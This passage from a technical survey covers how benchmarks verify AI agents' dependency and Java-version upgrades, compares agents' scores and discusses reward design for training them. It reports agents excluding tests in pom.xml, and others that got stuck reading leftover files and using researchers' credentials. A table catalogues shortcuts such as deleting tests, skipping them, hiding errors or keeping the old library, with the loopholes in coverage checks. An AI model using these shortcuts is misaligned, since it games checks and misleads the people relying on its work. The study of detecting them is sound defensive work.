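A move from Java 8 to 17 is harder, since the original tests were written for the old versions. The `FakeRequest` class from the first section no longer compiles with a newer servlet library, and one test file that doesn't compile stops Maven before it runs any test. Restoring every original test file would therefore cause some correct migrations to fail. A verifier could restore the files one at a time and keep the agent's version only where the original doesn't compile. A person would then have far fewer edits to read.

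The agent that migrated DaisyDiff excluded two tests in pom.xml, which restoring the test files would not undo. The verifier can't put the old pom.xml back either, because that file also contains the upgrade. It can ignore Maven's final verdict, though, and read the reports that Surefire writes for each test:

```python
import glob
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET

def passed(folder):
    names = set()
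    pattern = folder + "/**/surefire-reports/TEST-*.xml"
    for report in glob.glob(pattern, recursive=True):
        for case in ET.parse(report).getroot().iter("testcase"):
            bad = [t for t in ("failure", "error", "skipped")
                   if case.find(t) is not None]
            if not bad:
                names.add(case.get("classname") + "." + case.get("name"))
    return names

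lost = passed("before") - passed("after")
```

Here `before` holds the original project after a test run on Java 8, and `after` holds the migrated one after a run on Java 17. `lost` would contain DaisyDiff's two excluded tests and any tests that fail while `testFailureIgnore` keeps the build successful. The script would miss a test that returns early, since it still counts as passed. It can also raise false alarms, because JUnit 4 and JUnit 5 name the cases of a parameterized test differently. The list is therefore better used to prompt a review than to reject a migration automatically.

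Python projects usually keep their test options in a configuration file for pytest. *SWE-CHAIN* overrides that file during grading, so an agent gains nothing by editing it. The verifier also supplies stand-ins for functions that a test file imports but the agent's code lacks. Without them, one missing function would prevent every test in the file from running.

### Grading in a fresh container

An agent can also make changes outside the repository. It could replace a library in Maven's cache, or set an environment variable that reopens Java's internals for every Java program on the machine. Such changes may be honest attempts to get a build working, but they won't exist on anyone else's computer.

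Chen, Meng and colleagues therefore extract the agent's code changes and apply them in a new container. *SWE-CHAIN* also grades in a separate container, which is especially important there because the agent stays in one container for a chain of up to 17 releases. Hong and colleagues collect only the source files, without compiled output, and rebuild the program from them.

The agent's own container needs isolation too. *XStack* reports that while its benchmark was being built, agents that got stuck explored the machine, read files left over from other runs and used the researchers' credentials.

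A patch can still change settings inside the repository. For example, it could add `-DskipTests` to `.mvn/maven.config`, so the verifier should restore the `.mvn` folder along with the tests. The new container must also have the library versions the agent chose, or the verifier will reject correct upgrades, as Ding and colleagues found in their offline runs.

### Tests the agent never sees

Held-out tests, such as those in DepBench, also stop an agent from tailoring its code to specific test cases, because the agent cannot read the tests. Hong and colleagues keep their held-out tests in an image that stays separate from the agent's container.

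Held-out tests can also reject a program that behaves exactly as before when its behavior should have changed, as in the ArcadeDB task. But someone has to write them, and *MigrationBench* has no migrated versions to take them from. For a language migration, the verifier can instead compare the new program's output with the recorded output of the old one, as long as it allows for documented differences between Java versions.

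### The coverage rule

A verifier can also check whether the tests still run as much of the program as before. *FreshBrew* (May et al.) uses JaCoCo, a tool that records which lines of a Java program run, to measure coverage across all modules combined, and allows it to fall by at most 5 percentage points.

The limit is based on an audit of 50 migration attempts, which is a small sample for estimating how often the rule rejects legitimate work. If 25 of the attempts were legitimate and none exceeded the limit, the true rate of wrongful rejections could still be as high as 11% (at 95% confidence).

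Take a program with 10,000 lines, of which the tests run 7,000. Three changes have these effects:

| Change | Lines run | All lines | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000 | 10,000 | 70% | |
| Delete the tests that alone cover 300 lines | 6,700 | 10,000 | 67% | accepted |
| Delete a module with 900 of 2,000 lines covered, and its tests | 6,100 | 8,000 | 76% | accepted |
| Replace a module with 1,900 of 2,000 lines covered by a library | 5,100 | 8,000 | 64% | rejected |

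Deleting the tests lowers coverage by only 3 points, even though it leaves 300 lines untested. The loophole is larger in projects that barely meet *FreshBrew*'s 50% coverage minimum, where a 5-point drop means losing a tenth of everything the tests covered.

Deleting the module raises overall coverage by 6 points, because the tests cover only 45% of it. Reporting coverage for each module would expose the deletion, because the module would be missing from the results.

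The last change in the table is legitimate. The module could be a well-tested, home-made encoder that a standard library has made unnecessary. Removing it causes a 6-point drop, so the rule rejects the migration. A change that large is probably rare in a version upgrade, and the audit doesn't seem to have found one like it.

Coverage also counts a line as covered whether or not any test would notice a wrong result. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (2026) describes recorded runs that covered 78.1% of the branches in a COBOL program. Replaying those runs exposed only 214 of 450 single faults planted in the Java translation. Some of the faults lay in code that the runs never reached, and this was a translation between languages, so the share would differ for an upgrade, but high coverage can clearly still leave mistakes undetected.

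### Auditing for the old version

All the defences so far concern tests, and an agent that changes nothing can pass any test that the old program passes. An audit checks whether the old version is gone. For a version upgrade, a short script can do most of the audit by reading the class-file version number in every module, the dependency tree, and the lockfile. The lockfile shows whether an agent has kept a second copy of glob under another name, because npm records the package's real name there. The script also has to check which copy the project's own code imports.

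Replacing a whole technology leaves traces that no script can list in advance. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong and colleagues therefore write 5 to 10 questions for each task and have GPT-5.6 Sol answer them by reading the code before and after the migration. The model judges each question three times, and the majority verdict counts. If any question fails, the score is zero. One task is to move cmark, a text converter, from C to Rust. Its questions include whether the build still compiles any C and whether the Rust code really does the conversion.

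Two software engineers judged 156 of the submissions without seeing the model's verdicts, and they agreed with the model on 140. In 14 of the other 16, the model had rejected a migration that they considered genuine. At most two of those 14 could otherwise have been accepted, because the rest would have failed the behavioural tests.

In the cmark results, five submissions passed all 4,184 behavioural checks and left no C in their builds. The audit rejected them because the Rust code copied the C program statement by statement, including its manual handling of memory. That is a reasonable objection, since memory safety is the main reason to move to Rust. But Hong and colleagues' formal condition for a migration requires only that the new technology builds the program and the old one is gone, and these five arguably meet it.

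*XStack* combines fixed checks with a "cheat judge", and together they caught the cheating that remained in the finished benchmark. That cheating used material in the source project, such as a result that the original authors had published.

### Agents that search for differences

Fixed tests cover only the cases their author thought of, so Hong and colleagues add a third stage, in which six coding agents each get one hour with the original program and the migrated one. Five of them each focus on an assigned area, and the sixth may look anywhere. An agent can reject a submission only by handing in a test that passes on the original program and fails on the migrated one three times in a row.

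The agents found differences that few people would have written a test for. ChartMuseum, a server for software packages, sorts uploads by a line in the web request. The original cuts that line at the first space or semicolon, but one migrated version cut it only at the semicolon, so an extra space sent the upload to the wrong part of the program. In a YAML library, the original accepted a comma as the decimal mark in a time of day, but the migrated version treated such values as ordinary text.

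Each submission then gets a score between 0 and 1:

```
S = A × B × (0.4 + 0.6 × s/6)
```

*A* is 1 if the submission passes the audit and 0 otherwise. *B* is 1 if it passes every behavioural test and 0 otherwise. *s* is the number of verifying agents that found no difference. A submission scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 if it passes the audit and the tests and four of the six agents find no difference.

The formula treats similar faults very differently. Failing one of 21,769 fixed checks gives a score of 0, while a program in which all six agents found a fault still gets 0.4. Both are differences in behaviour that anyone can reproduce, so the number of accepted submissions is easier to interpret than the average score. The 520 runs, with models from 2026, ended like this:

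| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed both the audit and the fixed tests | 150 |
| Passed the fixed tests but failed the audit | 30 |
| Passed the audit but failed the fixed tests | 252 |
| Passed both, but a verifying agent found a difference | 60 |
| Accepted | 28 |

Hong and colleagues say the 30 runs kept the program's behaviour by skipping the migration, though five of them are the cmark rewrites. The verifying agents checked 88 submissions and 60 failed, with a median time of 17 minutes to find a difference.

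The number of submissions that pass depends on how capable the verifying agents' models are. Two of the six agents used Claude Opus 5 and found a difference in more than half of the submissions. The other four used weaker models, and each found a difference in about a quarter. Without the two Opus 5 agents, 46 submissions would have passed instead of 28. More capable models have come out since Hong and colleagues published these results in August 2026, and they would probably find differences in some of the 28.

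None of these tasks is a version upgrade, so the counts are weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat or fail when upgrading from Java 8 to 17. The method could carry over, but the verifying agents would need to know which differences to ignore. For cmark, Hong and colleagues list 15 areas that the agents may test and 11 that they may not, such as the internal layout of data. A list for Java 17 would have to rule out testing the wording of error messages, which newer Java versions have changed, and specify whether a missing hyphen in a date counts as a difference.

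In a library upgrade, the comparison can even lead an agent to accept incorrect code and reject correct code. An agent that compared the two versions of ArcadeDB would accept the programs that kept the old sum and reject the maintainers' own repair.

The same technique can help during the migration itself. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), several agents each write a version of a program in Lean, a language also used for mathematical proofs. Other agents look for inputs on which the versions might disagree, and the original program's output is taken as correct. The researchers generated 33,671 tests this way for 40 programs and used the results to choose a version and repair it. A company upgrading its own code could do the same without held-out tests, because it has the old program.

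### Correct upgrades that fail the checks

Any defence that forbids something can also reject an honest upgrade. The most obvious risk comes from rules that protect tests, because when a library drops a function, the test for that function has to go too. Luo and colleagues found that the maintainers' own test changes removed tests in 39 of DepBench's 203 tasks, or 19%. A rule that no test may disappear could reject the maintainers' solutions to all 39. A rule that the number of tests may not fall would reject fewer, because some of the changes also added replacement tests.

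*MigrationBench* (Liu et al.) has a rule of this kind, which compares the names of `@Test` methods before and after migration. It blocks deletion well, but read strictly, it also rejects an agent that renames a test or adds one for something the upgrade might have broken. JUnit 3-style tests have no `@Test` annotation, so moving them to JUnit 5 would change the list of names even if every test was kept.

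The rule probably does less harm in *MigrationBench* than it would in DepBench. A language migration should preserve behaviour, so most old tests should still apply. However, the maximal goal in *MigrationBench* includes upgrading libraries to new major versions, which may well make some tests obsolete.

Held-out tests have a different weakness. They can require something the instructions never mentioned, such as one particular number type in renoglaab, where two were permitted.

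Loosening the checks would let more shortcuts through. It seems better to leave some results undecided until a person reviews them. If an agent removes a test, it could state which test and why, and a person could decide whether the removal was justified. This is practical for a benchmark of 200 tasks, but not for one with 5,000.

### FreshBrew and MigrationBench on each other

The teams that built the two Java benchmarks have criticized each other's checks. May and colleagues write that benchmarks such as *MigrationBench* "lack the necessary safeguards to prevent reward hacking". Liu and colleagues reply that *FreshBrew* has "a less comprehensive curation and evaluation pipeline".

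May and colleagues overstate their case, since *MigrationBench*'s criteria would have rejected the DaisyDiff migration. The criteria would also reject two of the changes that the coverage rule accepts in the example above, because Maven would run fewer tests after either one. But native-lib-loader and ddd-leaven-v2 would probably pass, even though coverage fell in both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't enforce coverage and recommend writing more tests where it is low.

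The criticism of *FreshBrew*'s evaluation is fair, because it does not check which Java version the compiler targets, how many tests run or whether the libraries are current. The criticism of its choice of projects is less convincing. *MigrationBench* searches each project's history more thoroughly, but only *FreshBrew* makes sure that every project fails on Java 17 before the agent starts.

Adding *MigrationBench*'s criteria to *FreshBrew* would be easy, as all the projects use Maven. Adding *FreshBrew*'s coverage rule to *MigrationBench* would not work, because many projects in the full set have so few tests that the rule would probably never apply. If tests cover 4% of a project's lines, for example, an agent could delete them all and lower coverage by only 4 percentage points. Even both sets of checks together would miss a weakened assertion or a build that ignores failing tests.

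### Shortcuts and defences

The table shows how five defences, all applied in a fresh container, handle the shortcuts from the previous section. "Partly" means the result depends on details such as how many lines a deleted test covered. For the verifying agents, it means they can find the fault behind the shortcut but not the shortcut itself. The table covers the scripted version audit. A model that reads the whole change could in principle notice any of these shortcuts, though it would make some mistakes.

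| Shortcut | Restored or held-out tests | Results compared test by test | Coverage rule | Version audit | Verifying agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete tests | yes | yes | partly | no | partly |
| Exclude tests in the build settings | no | yes | partly | no | partly |
| Make tests skip themselves | yes | partly | partly | no | partly |
| Weaken what tests check | yes | no | no | no | partly |
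| Make the build ignore failing tests | no | yes | no | no | partly |
| Remove a module | no | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Catch an error and hide it | partly | no | no | no | partly |
| Replace a library with a stand-in | partly | no | no | yes | partly |
| Leave the old version in place | partly | no | no | yes | no |
| Change only the declared version | partly | no | no | yes | no |
| Keep a copy of the old library | no | no | no | yes | no |
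| Add a layer that restores old behaviour | held-out tests only | no | no | no | no |

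## How well agents perform upgrades

The best agents of 2025 and 2026 completed about half of the tasks on benchmarks whose upgrades need real repairs. They did so both when moving Java projects to Java 17 and when repairing programs after a library upgrade, but the benchmarks differ so much that the similar results are partly a coincidence. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested.

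### Java 8 to Java 17 and 21

For *FreshBrew*, May and colleagues ran seven models in 2025 in smolagents, an open-source harness from Hugging Face. A migration counted as successful if the project compiled, passed its original tests and kept its test coverage.

| Model or tool (2025) | Harness | Java 8 to 17 | Java 8 to 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | smolagents | 52.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google's Agent Development Kit | 48.4% | 37.2% |
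| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's Agent Development Kit | 47.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | smolagents | 47.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | smolagents | 30.9% | 24.9% |
| o3-mini | smolagents | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Arcee Coder-Large | smolagents | 21.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3 | smolagents | 15.9% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | smolagents | 10.7% | 12.4% |
| OpenRewrite | none | 7.0% | 7.5% |

Most models did only slightly worse on Java 21, probably because most of the breakage comes from changes up to Java 17, which affect both migrations. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

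The models also failed in different ways. May and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify each failure from the agent's last ten steps, and agreed with it on 19 of the 20 cases they checked by hand. Over 70% of DeepSeek-V3's failures were behavioural, meaning that it repeated itself, invented commands or made no useful edits. GPT-4.1 failed mostly on changes to Java itself, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures were spread more evenly across categories.

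OpenRewrite's 7.0% success rate counts as failures the 69 projects it could not parse. Among the other 159, it succeeded on 10.1% and got 78.0% to compile. May and colleagues point out that developers use the tool to save time rather than to finish a migration on its own, and a project that compiles is a useful start.

On *MigrationBench*'s 300 selected projects, Liu and colleagues and Amazon Science's leaderboard give these results for Java 17. All the models ran in Strands, Amazon's agent framework:

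| Model or tool | Date | Minimal migration | Maximal migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2026 | 71.67% | 53.33% |
| GLM-5 | April 2026 | not tested | 45.33% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | April 2026 | not tested | 22.33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | April 2026 | not tested | 6.33% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | May 2026 | 44.14% | not tested |
| OpenRewrite | | 16.33% | 2.00% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's two scores come from different agents, because the one that reached 71.67% had no instruction to update the libraries.

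DeepSeek-V3.1 made an average of 46 model calls per project, almost as many as GLM-5, which succeeded seven times as often. Its failures were therefore not due to stopping early.

In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, Liu and colleagues reported 62.33% minimal and 27.33% maximal migration with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. The maximal score nearly doubled in under a year, but the better model explains only part of the gain because the agent also changed.

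### Why the two Java benchmarks give different rates

No language model appears in both sets of results, but OpenRewrite does. It scored 7.0% on *FreshBrew* and 16.33% on *MigrationBench*'s minimal goal, so the choice of projects and checks can probably more than double a score. (The recipes differed slightly, since May and colleagues used the one for Java 21.)

*FreshBrew* leaves out projects that already build on Java 17, which made up 73% of the working Java 8 projects that May and colleagues found. An agent that migrated all of the excluded projects and 52.3% of the rest would score 87% on the whole pool. *MigrationBench* keeps such projects, though probably a smaller share of them. OpenRewrite raises the Java version automatically, so it should have succeeded on many of these projects, but its overall success rate was only 16.33%.

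*FreshBrew* and *MigrationBench* also check upgrades differently. *FreshBrew* has a coverage rule that *MigrationBench* lacks, and this rule lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by about 11 percentage points. *MigrationBench*'s maximal goal requires the library upgrades as well.

### Repairing code after a library upgrade

*Byam* tested what models could do in early 2025 without an agent. Of the 243 BUMP updates that broke compilation, the researchers kept the 103 that could be fixed by editing the Java code. They excluded updates that needed a newer Java version, for example. For each file with errors, the model received the code and the compiler's message and returned a corrected file. It couldn't run the build or try again.

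One of the updates changed a library that the billing project billy uses to produce PDF files. The new version no longer lets a program create a `FopFactory` without saying where its files are. o3-mini repaired it like this:

```java
// before, for version 1.0
FopFactory fopFactory = FopFactory.newInstance();

// o3-mini's repair, for version 2.2
FopFactory fopFactory = FopFactory.newInstance(new File(".").toURI());
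```

o3-mini did best of the five models and repaired 28 of the 103 builds (27%). DeepSeek-V3 reached 22 at most, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 13. The 28 required a prompt that contained the faulty line, a list of changes in the library and instructions to reason step by step. With only the code and the error message, o3-mini still repaired 24, so the extra information helped little.

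A build succeeds only if every error is gone and the tests pass. o3-mini fixed 78% of the individual compilation errors but a much smaller share of builds. The prompt also forbade changing any method's signature (its name, inputs and result type), which ruled out the correct repair for some upgrades.

DepBench tests full agents, which can build the project and read the errors. Luo and colleagues ran ten combinations of model and harness on its 203 tasks in 2026, with a limit of 60 minutes per task:

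| Tasks solved, of 203 | Copilot CLI | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 99 | 70 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 | not run | 84 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57 | not run | 57 | 53 |

The best score on DepBench is 49.3%, or 100 tasks solved, and 65 tasks were not solved by any combination. DepBench contains only upgrades that needed human edits, so agents should succeed much more often on everyday upgrades, most of which break nothing.

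Luo and colleagues ran each combination once per task. The 95% confidence interval for the best score is 42.5% to 56.1%, so Copilot CLI's one-task lead over Codex is meaningless. In the first version of the paper, from August 2026, Codex led with 104 tasks solved, five more than in the current version.

Blocking the projects' repositories during the runs could not stop models from using any public repairs they had learned in training. If models relied on such repairs, the scores overstate how well they would handle upgrades that nobody has done yet. Comparing scores on upgrades from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff would roughly show the size of this effect.

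### The same model in different harnesses

GPT-5.5 solved 30 more tasks in Copilot CLI than in Claude Code. The 95% confidence interval for this gap is 8.3 to 21.0 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The labels that Luo and colleagues collected for failed runs suggest where the difference comes from:

| GPT-5.5 in | Tasks solved | Failures with an installation or build problem | Failures that ran out of time | Failures with no upgrade attempted |
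|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI | 100 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Codex | 99 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| OpenCode | 81 | 14 | 36 | 24 |
| Claude Code | 70 | 38 | 21 | 2 |

In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 had trouble installing the new library or getting the build to start, and in OpenCode it often ran out of time. Neither problem has much to do with adapting code. More than half of the gap between Copilot CLI and Claude Code comes from Maven projects, where GPT-5.5 solved 38 tasks in Copilot CLI and 22 in Claude Code.

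Luo and colleagues did not separately vary the tools, time limits and reasoning settings that each harness includes. The harness's effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8's scores differ by only nine tasks between harnesses, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by four. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better in Copilot CLI than in Anthropic's Claude Code, so a company's own harness isn't always the best one for its model.

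GPT-5.5 solved 46 tasks in all four harnesses, 77 in none and 80 in one to three. The results on some of those 80 would probably also vary between runs in the same harness, but with only one run in each, it's impossible to tell how many. A team that ran all four harnesses could complete 126 of the upgrades if it could recognise the correct results without the held-out tests.

### Installed upgrades and chains of releases

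DepMigrate, the migration part of *BeyondSWE*, gives the agent the new library already installed, which removes the installation problems, but the scores are no higher. Chen, Meng and colleagues ran eight models from 2025 and 2026 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The models solved between 33.15% (Seed-Coder-2.0) and 44.38% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the 178 tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 37.50% in OpenHands and 44.38% in Codex, where it used a very high reasoning setting. The developers' solutions to the DepMigrate tasks change 8.4 files on average, whereas 70% of the *Byam* updates had errors in only one file.

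Since Chen, Meng and colleagues also ran some older models in OpenHands, their results give a rough idea of progress:

| Older model | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.52% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.27% | GPT-5.4 | 37.50% |
| GLM-4.7 | 39.89% | GLM-5 | 42.13% |
| Kimi-K2 | 39.53% | Kimi-K2.5 | 39.89% |

Only DeepSeek's gain is more than a few tasks.

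*SWE-CHAIN*, in which agents write a Python package's next releases, shows a larger jump between model versions. In runs from April and May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour, compared with 44.3% for Opus 4.6, though Opus 4.6 ran at a lower reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 57.5%, and the average over nine combinations of model and coding tool was 44.8%. Agents had one chance per release to repair errors that stopped the tests from running, and these scores include those repairs.

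Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $150 per chain of releases and GPT-5.5 about $131, or more than $10 per release. GPT-5.4 in Codex cost $40 per chain and made 47.5% of the tests pass.

The researchers also varied how much they told the agent about each release of pytest 8. Given only a description of the problems, Claude Opus 4.7 made 62.6% of the new tests pass, but its precision was 7.8%, meaning it broke far more tests than it fixed. When the instructions also listed expectations and constraints, precision rose to 88.1%, while the share of new tests passing barely changed. Telling an agent what must stay the same therefore seems worthwhile, although this is a single chain, and one mistake that stops most of the tests from running can produce a precision as low as 7.8%. But GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern.

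Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests newer models on a related task, rewriting working programs in another language. At the end of October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.83%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.17% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.74%. The task tests whether a model can preserve behaviour, but it involves no conflicts between library versions, so the scores are only a loose guide to how well models perform upgrades.

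### Why library upgrades fail

Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol labelled DepBench's 1,262 failed runs, sometimes with more than one label for a run. These are the five most common labels:

| Label | All failures | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete migration | 36.5% | 36.9% | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| Wrong behaviour | 31.5% | 41.6% | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 28.6% | 22.9% | 27.5% | 34.4% |
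| Installation or build problem | 17.0% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 19.5% |
| Ran out of time | 14.8% | 15.6% | 15.8% | 13.1% |

In an incomplete migration, the agent starts the right change but misses some of the places that need it. Wrong behaviour means the adapted code runs but does the wrong thing. A wrong diagnosis leads the agent to fix a different problem, for example when it treats a removed function as a network fault.

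Gemini 3.5 Flash solved the fewest tasks and misdiagnosed the problem most often. Claude Opus 4.8 more often diagnosed the problem correctly but then produced the wrong result. *FreshBrew* found a similar difference between weak and strong models in 2025, so better models seem to get further into an upgrade before they fail. The two labelling models agreed only moderately, so the labels are too uncertain to support conclusions from differences of a few percentage points.

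They also saw the maintainers' repair, which could lead them to count a valid alternative as an omission, as the GitLab case illustrates.

The maintainers of renoglaab changed GitLab's identification numbers from `int` to `int64` throughout the program, while GPT-5.5 left a helper function that converted them back to `int`, as the library's migration guide allows. The held-out test then failed:

```
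expected: []int64([]int64(1))
actual:   []int([]int(1))
```

Both lists contain the number 1, but Go treats `int` and `int64` as different types even on machines where both have 64 bits. The agents' version would work on an ordinary 64-bit server. The maintainers' solution is safer because `int` can't hold numbers above 2,147,483,647 on a 32-bit machine, so the agents' conversion would corrupt larger identifiers there.

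The Gremlin case, from ArcadeDB, involves a change in behaviour. When a sum is too large for its type, the new version of the query engine switches to the next larger type, from `byte` to `short` to `int` to `long`, and throws an exception only if even `long` is too small:

```java
gremlin("Long.MAX_VALUE + 1")               // now throws "long overflow"
gremlin("BigInteger(Long.MAX_VALUE) + 1")   // still works
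```

The maintainers kept the new arithmetic and changed the comparison code, which relied on an exception that the new engine no longer has. GPT-5.5 instead restored the old arithmetic, which took more work and gave the wrong answer. The repository's old test probably encouraged this because it still expected the old result. An agent that trusts such a test will treat an intended change as a bug.

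Agents also often produce code that compiles but doesn't work correctly when they migrate programs between frameworks. In one migration direction tested in *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini CLI got 79% of the applications to compile and 66% to start on a server, but only 8% passed the behavioural tests.

### What makes an upgrade hard

DepBench's JavaScript and Rust tasks were harder for GPT-5.5 than its Java tasks:

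| Package manager | Tasks | Solved in Copilot CLI | Solved in none of the four harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm or Yarn (JavaScript) | 68 | 27 | 34 |
| Maven (Java) | 65 | 38 | 16 |
| Go | 40 | 20 | 13 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| Python | 10 | 6 | 4 |

GPT-5.5 also failed in every harness on half of the Rust tasks, even though Rust has a very strict compiler. The lack of a compiler to point out outdated calls may therefore not explain why plain JavaScript is hard, though the comparison is weak because there were only 20 Rust tasks. In actix, a Rust framework for concurrent programs, an upgrade of the parsing library syn affected several pieces of code that generate other code, and fixing the first compilation error left other pieces following the old version's rules.

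The size of the change to the held-out tests is a better guide to difficulty. The tasks that GPT-5.5 never solved change 76.3 lines of tests in 4.1 files on average, and the tasks it solved in all four harnesses change 36.7 lines in 2.2 files. The kind of change matters as well:

| Change to the held-out tests | Tasks | Never solved by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of change to tests of behaviour | 55 | 29 (52.7%) |
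| Only corrections to existing tests | 87 | 36 (41.4%) |
| Only new tests | 14 | 4 (28.6%) |
| Only test data or setup | 47 | 8 (17.0%) |

Luo and colleagues suggest that a large change to the tests reflects an upgrade with effects in many places. A larger rewrite by the maintainers probably also increases the chance that a test requires something the agent could not have known, such as a particular number type.

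GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI solved 34 of the 47 tasks (72%) whose tests change only data or setup, and 66 of the other 156 (42.3%). The first group may have easier upgrades or tests that miss more faulty repairs, so 42.3% is the safer estimate of how often this agent gets the new behaviour right.

Agents were less successful at migrating larger Java projects. In *FreshBrew*, every model's success rate fell as projects had more dependencies, lines of code and tests. In *MigrationBench*, the projects that the simplest agent failed to migrate fully had more modules and more Java files (176.5 against 123.4 on average).

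Successful projects there averaged 355 test cases and failures 70, which seems to suggest the opposite, but a single outlier probably explains the difference. One project in the set has 14,450 test cases, enough to raise the average of the 46 successful projects by more than 300 if it is among them.

In *SWE-CHAIN*, the average share of new tests that passed ranged from 23.3% to 68.5% across the 12 chains. The package manager conan and the data library xarray were among the hardest. Codebase size alone doesn't explain the differences. For example, agents did worse on the packaging tool poetry than on pytest, although poetry has about a quarter as much code, because each poetry release changed more of it.

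## Using upgrade tasks to train agents

The verifier that scores an agent on a benchmark can also help train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts. Upgrade tasks suit this method because a program can grade them. But training runs the checks thousands of times, so slow builds add up to a lot of compute time, and a shortcut that passes the checks earns the same reward as a proper upgrade.

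### From a verdict to an update

Amazon offers a toolkit for training agents on its cloud and uses *MigrationBench* as one of the examples. According to *Strands MigrationBench Agent* and AgentCore RL Toolkit's *Overview*, training goes roughly like this:

1. The toolkit starts a separate small virtual machine for each attempt and loads a Java 8 project into it.
2. The model edits pom.xml and the source files and runs Maven until the build passes on Java 17 or the attempt ends.
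3. A reward function checks the project and returns a number.
4. The training program uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, and later attempts use the adjusted model.

An attempt can last up to eight hours, and AWS Labs' *AgentCore RL Toolkit* promises thousands of attempts in parallel.

For the fourth step, many projects use GRPO or its relative GSPO, which compare several attempts at the same task. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used GSPO to train the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks with eight attempts each. Every attempt gets an advantage, which determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages it:

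```
advantage = (reward - average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

If two of the eight attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successes get an advantage of about +1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

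A task needs a verifier that can tell a good result from a bad one. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), which builds tasks for writing whole projects, checks this by requiring that the reference solution earn the full reward and the untouched starting state earn zero. Every *FreshBrew* project meets the second condition because none builds on Java 17 before the migration. Some *MigrationBench* projects would fail it if the reward covered only the build and the tests.

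### All-or-nothing rewards and partial credit

The simplest reward is 1 for a finished upgrade and 0 for anything else, but it wastes many attempts on hard tasks. When training compares attempts in groups of eight, the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all get the same reward. This happens with probability *q*<sup>8</sup> + (1 − *q*)<sup>8</sup>, where *q* is the model's success rate. Mehta and colleagues calculate that this is 43% for a success rate of 10% and 66% for 5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 achieved a maximal migration for 6.33% of *MigrationBench*'s selected projects, so it would learn nothing from at least 59% of its groups.

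Partial credit gives the algorithm something to compare, but it can also pay for work that leads nowhere. Take an invented project with 40 tests that needs a new major version of a library. Only one module uses the library, and 8 of the tests cover that module. The table compares four rewards:

- The **sum** gives 0.2 if the project compiles, 0.3 if the dependency tree shows the new version, and up to 0.5 for the share of the 40 tests that pass.
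- The **test share** is the share of the 40 tests that pass after the verifier has installed the new version itself.
- The **gated** reward is zero unless the project builds on the new version and the 32 unrelated tests pass. It then pays for the share of the other 8 that pass.
- The last reward is **all or nothing**.

| What the agent leaves behind | Sum | Test share | Gated | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
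| The untouched project | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A new version number, and code that no longer compiles | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A good repair with one compilation error left | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A project without the module and its 8 tests | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A repair that still fails 4 tests | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A finished upgrade | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the sum, an agent that does nothing earns more than twice as much as one that is a single error away from a working build. Each part of the sum is easy to earn alone. Deleting or stubbing out the failing code makes a project compile, keeping the old library keeps the tests passing, and editing one line of the manifest sets the version. Under the test share, the first two rows earn nothing, but deleting the module still earns 0.8.

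The gated reward adapts an idea from Mehta and colleagues. In their repository tasks, the reward is the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass, and it drops to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. An agent that passes 3 of 12 fail-to-pass tests gets 0.25, and one that passes all 12 but fails a pass-to-pass test gets 0.

Their rule needs changes to work for upgrades. If tests are classified by their results on the old version, all 40 pass, so they are all pass-to-pass tests and the reward is all or nothing again. If they are classified by their results on the new version without a repair, nothing compiles, so all 40 are fail-to-pass tests and there are no pass-to-pass tests left for the gate. The rule therefore requires working out which tests depend on the library, perhaps from coverage data recorded before the upgrade. Even then, the good repair with one remaining error earns nothing, as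 with the other strict rewards.

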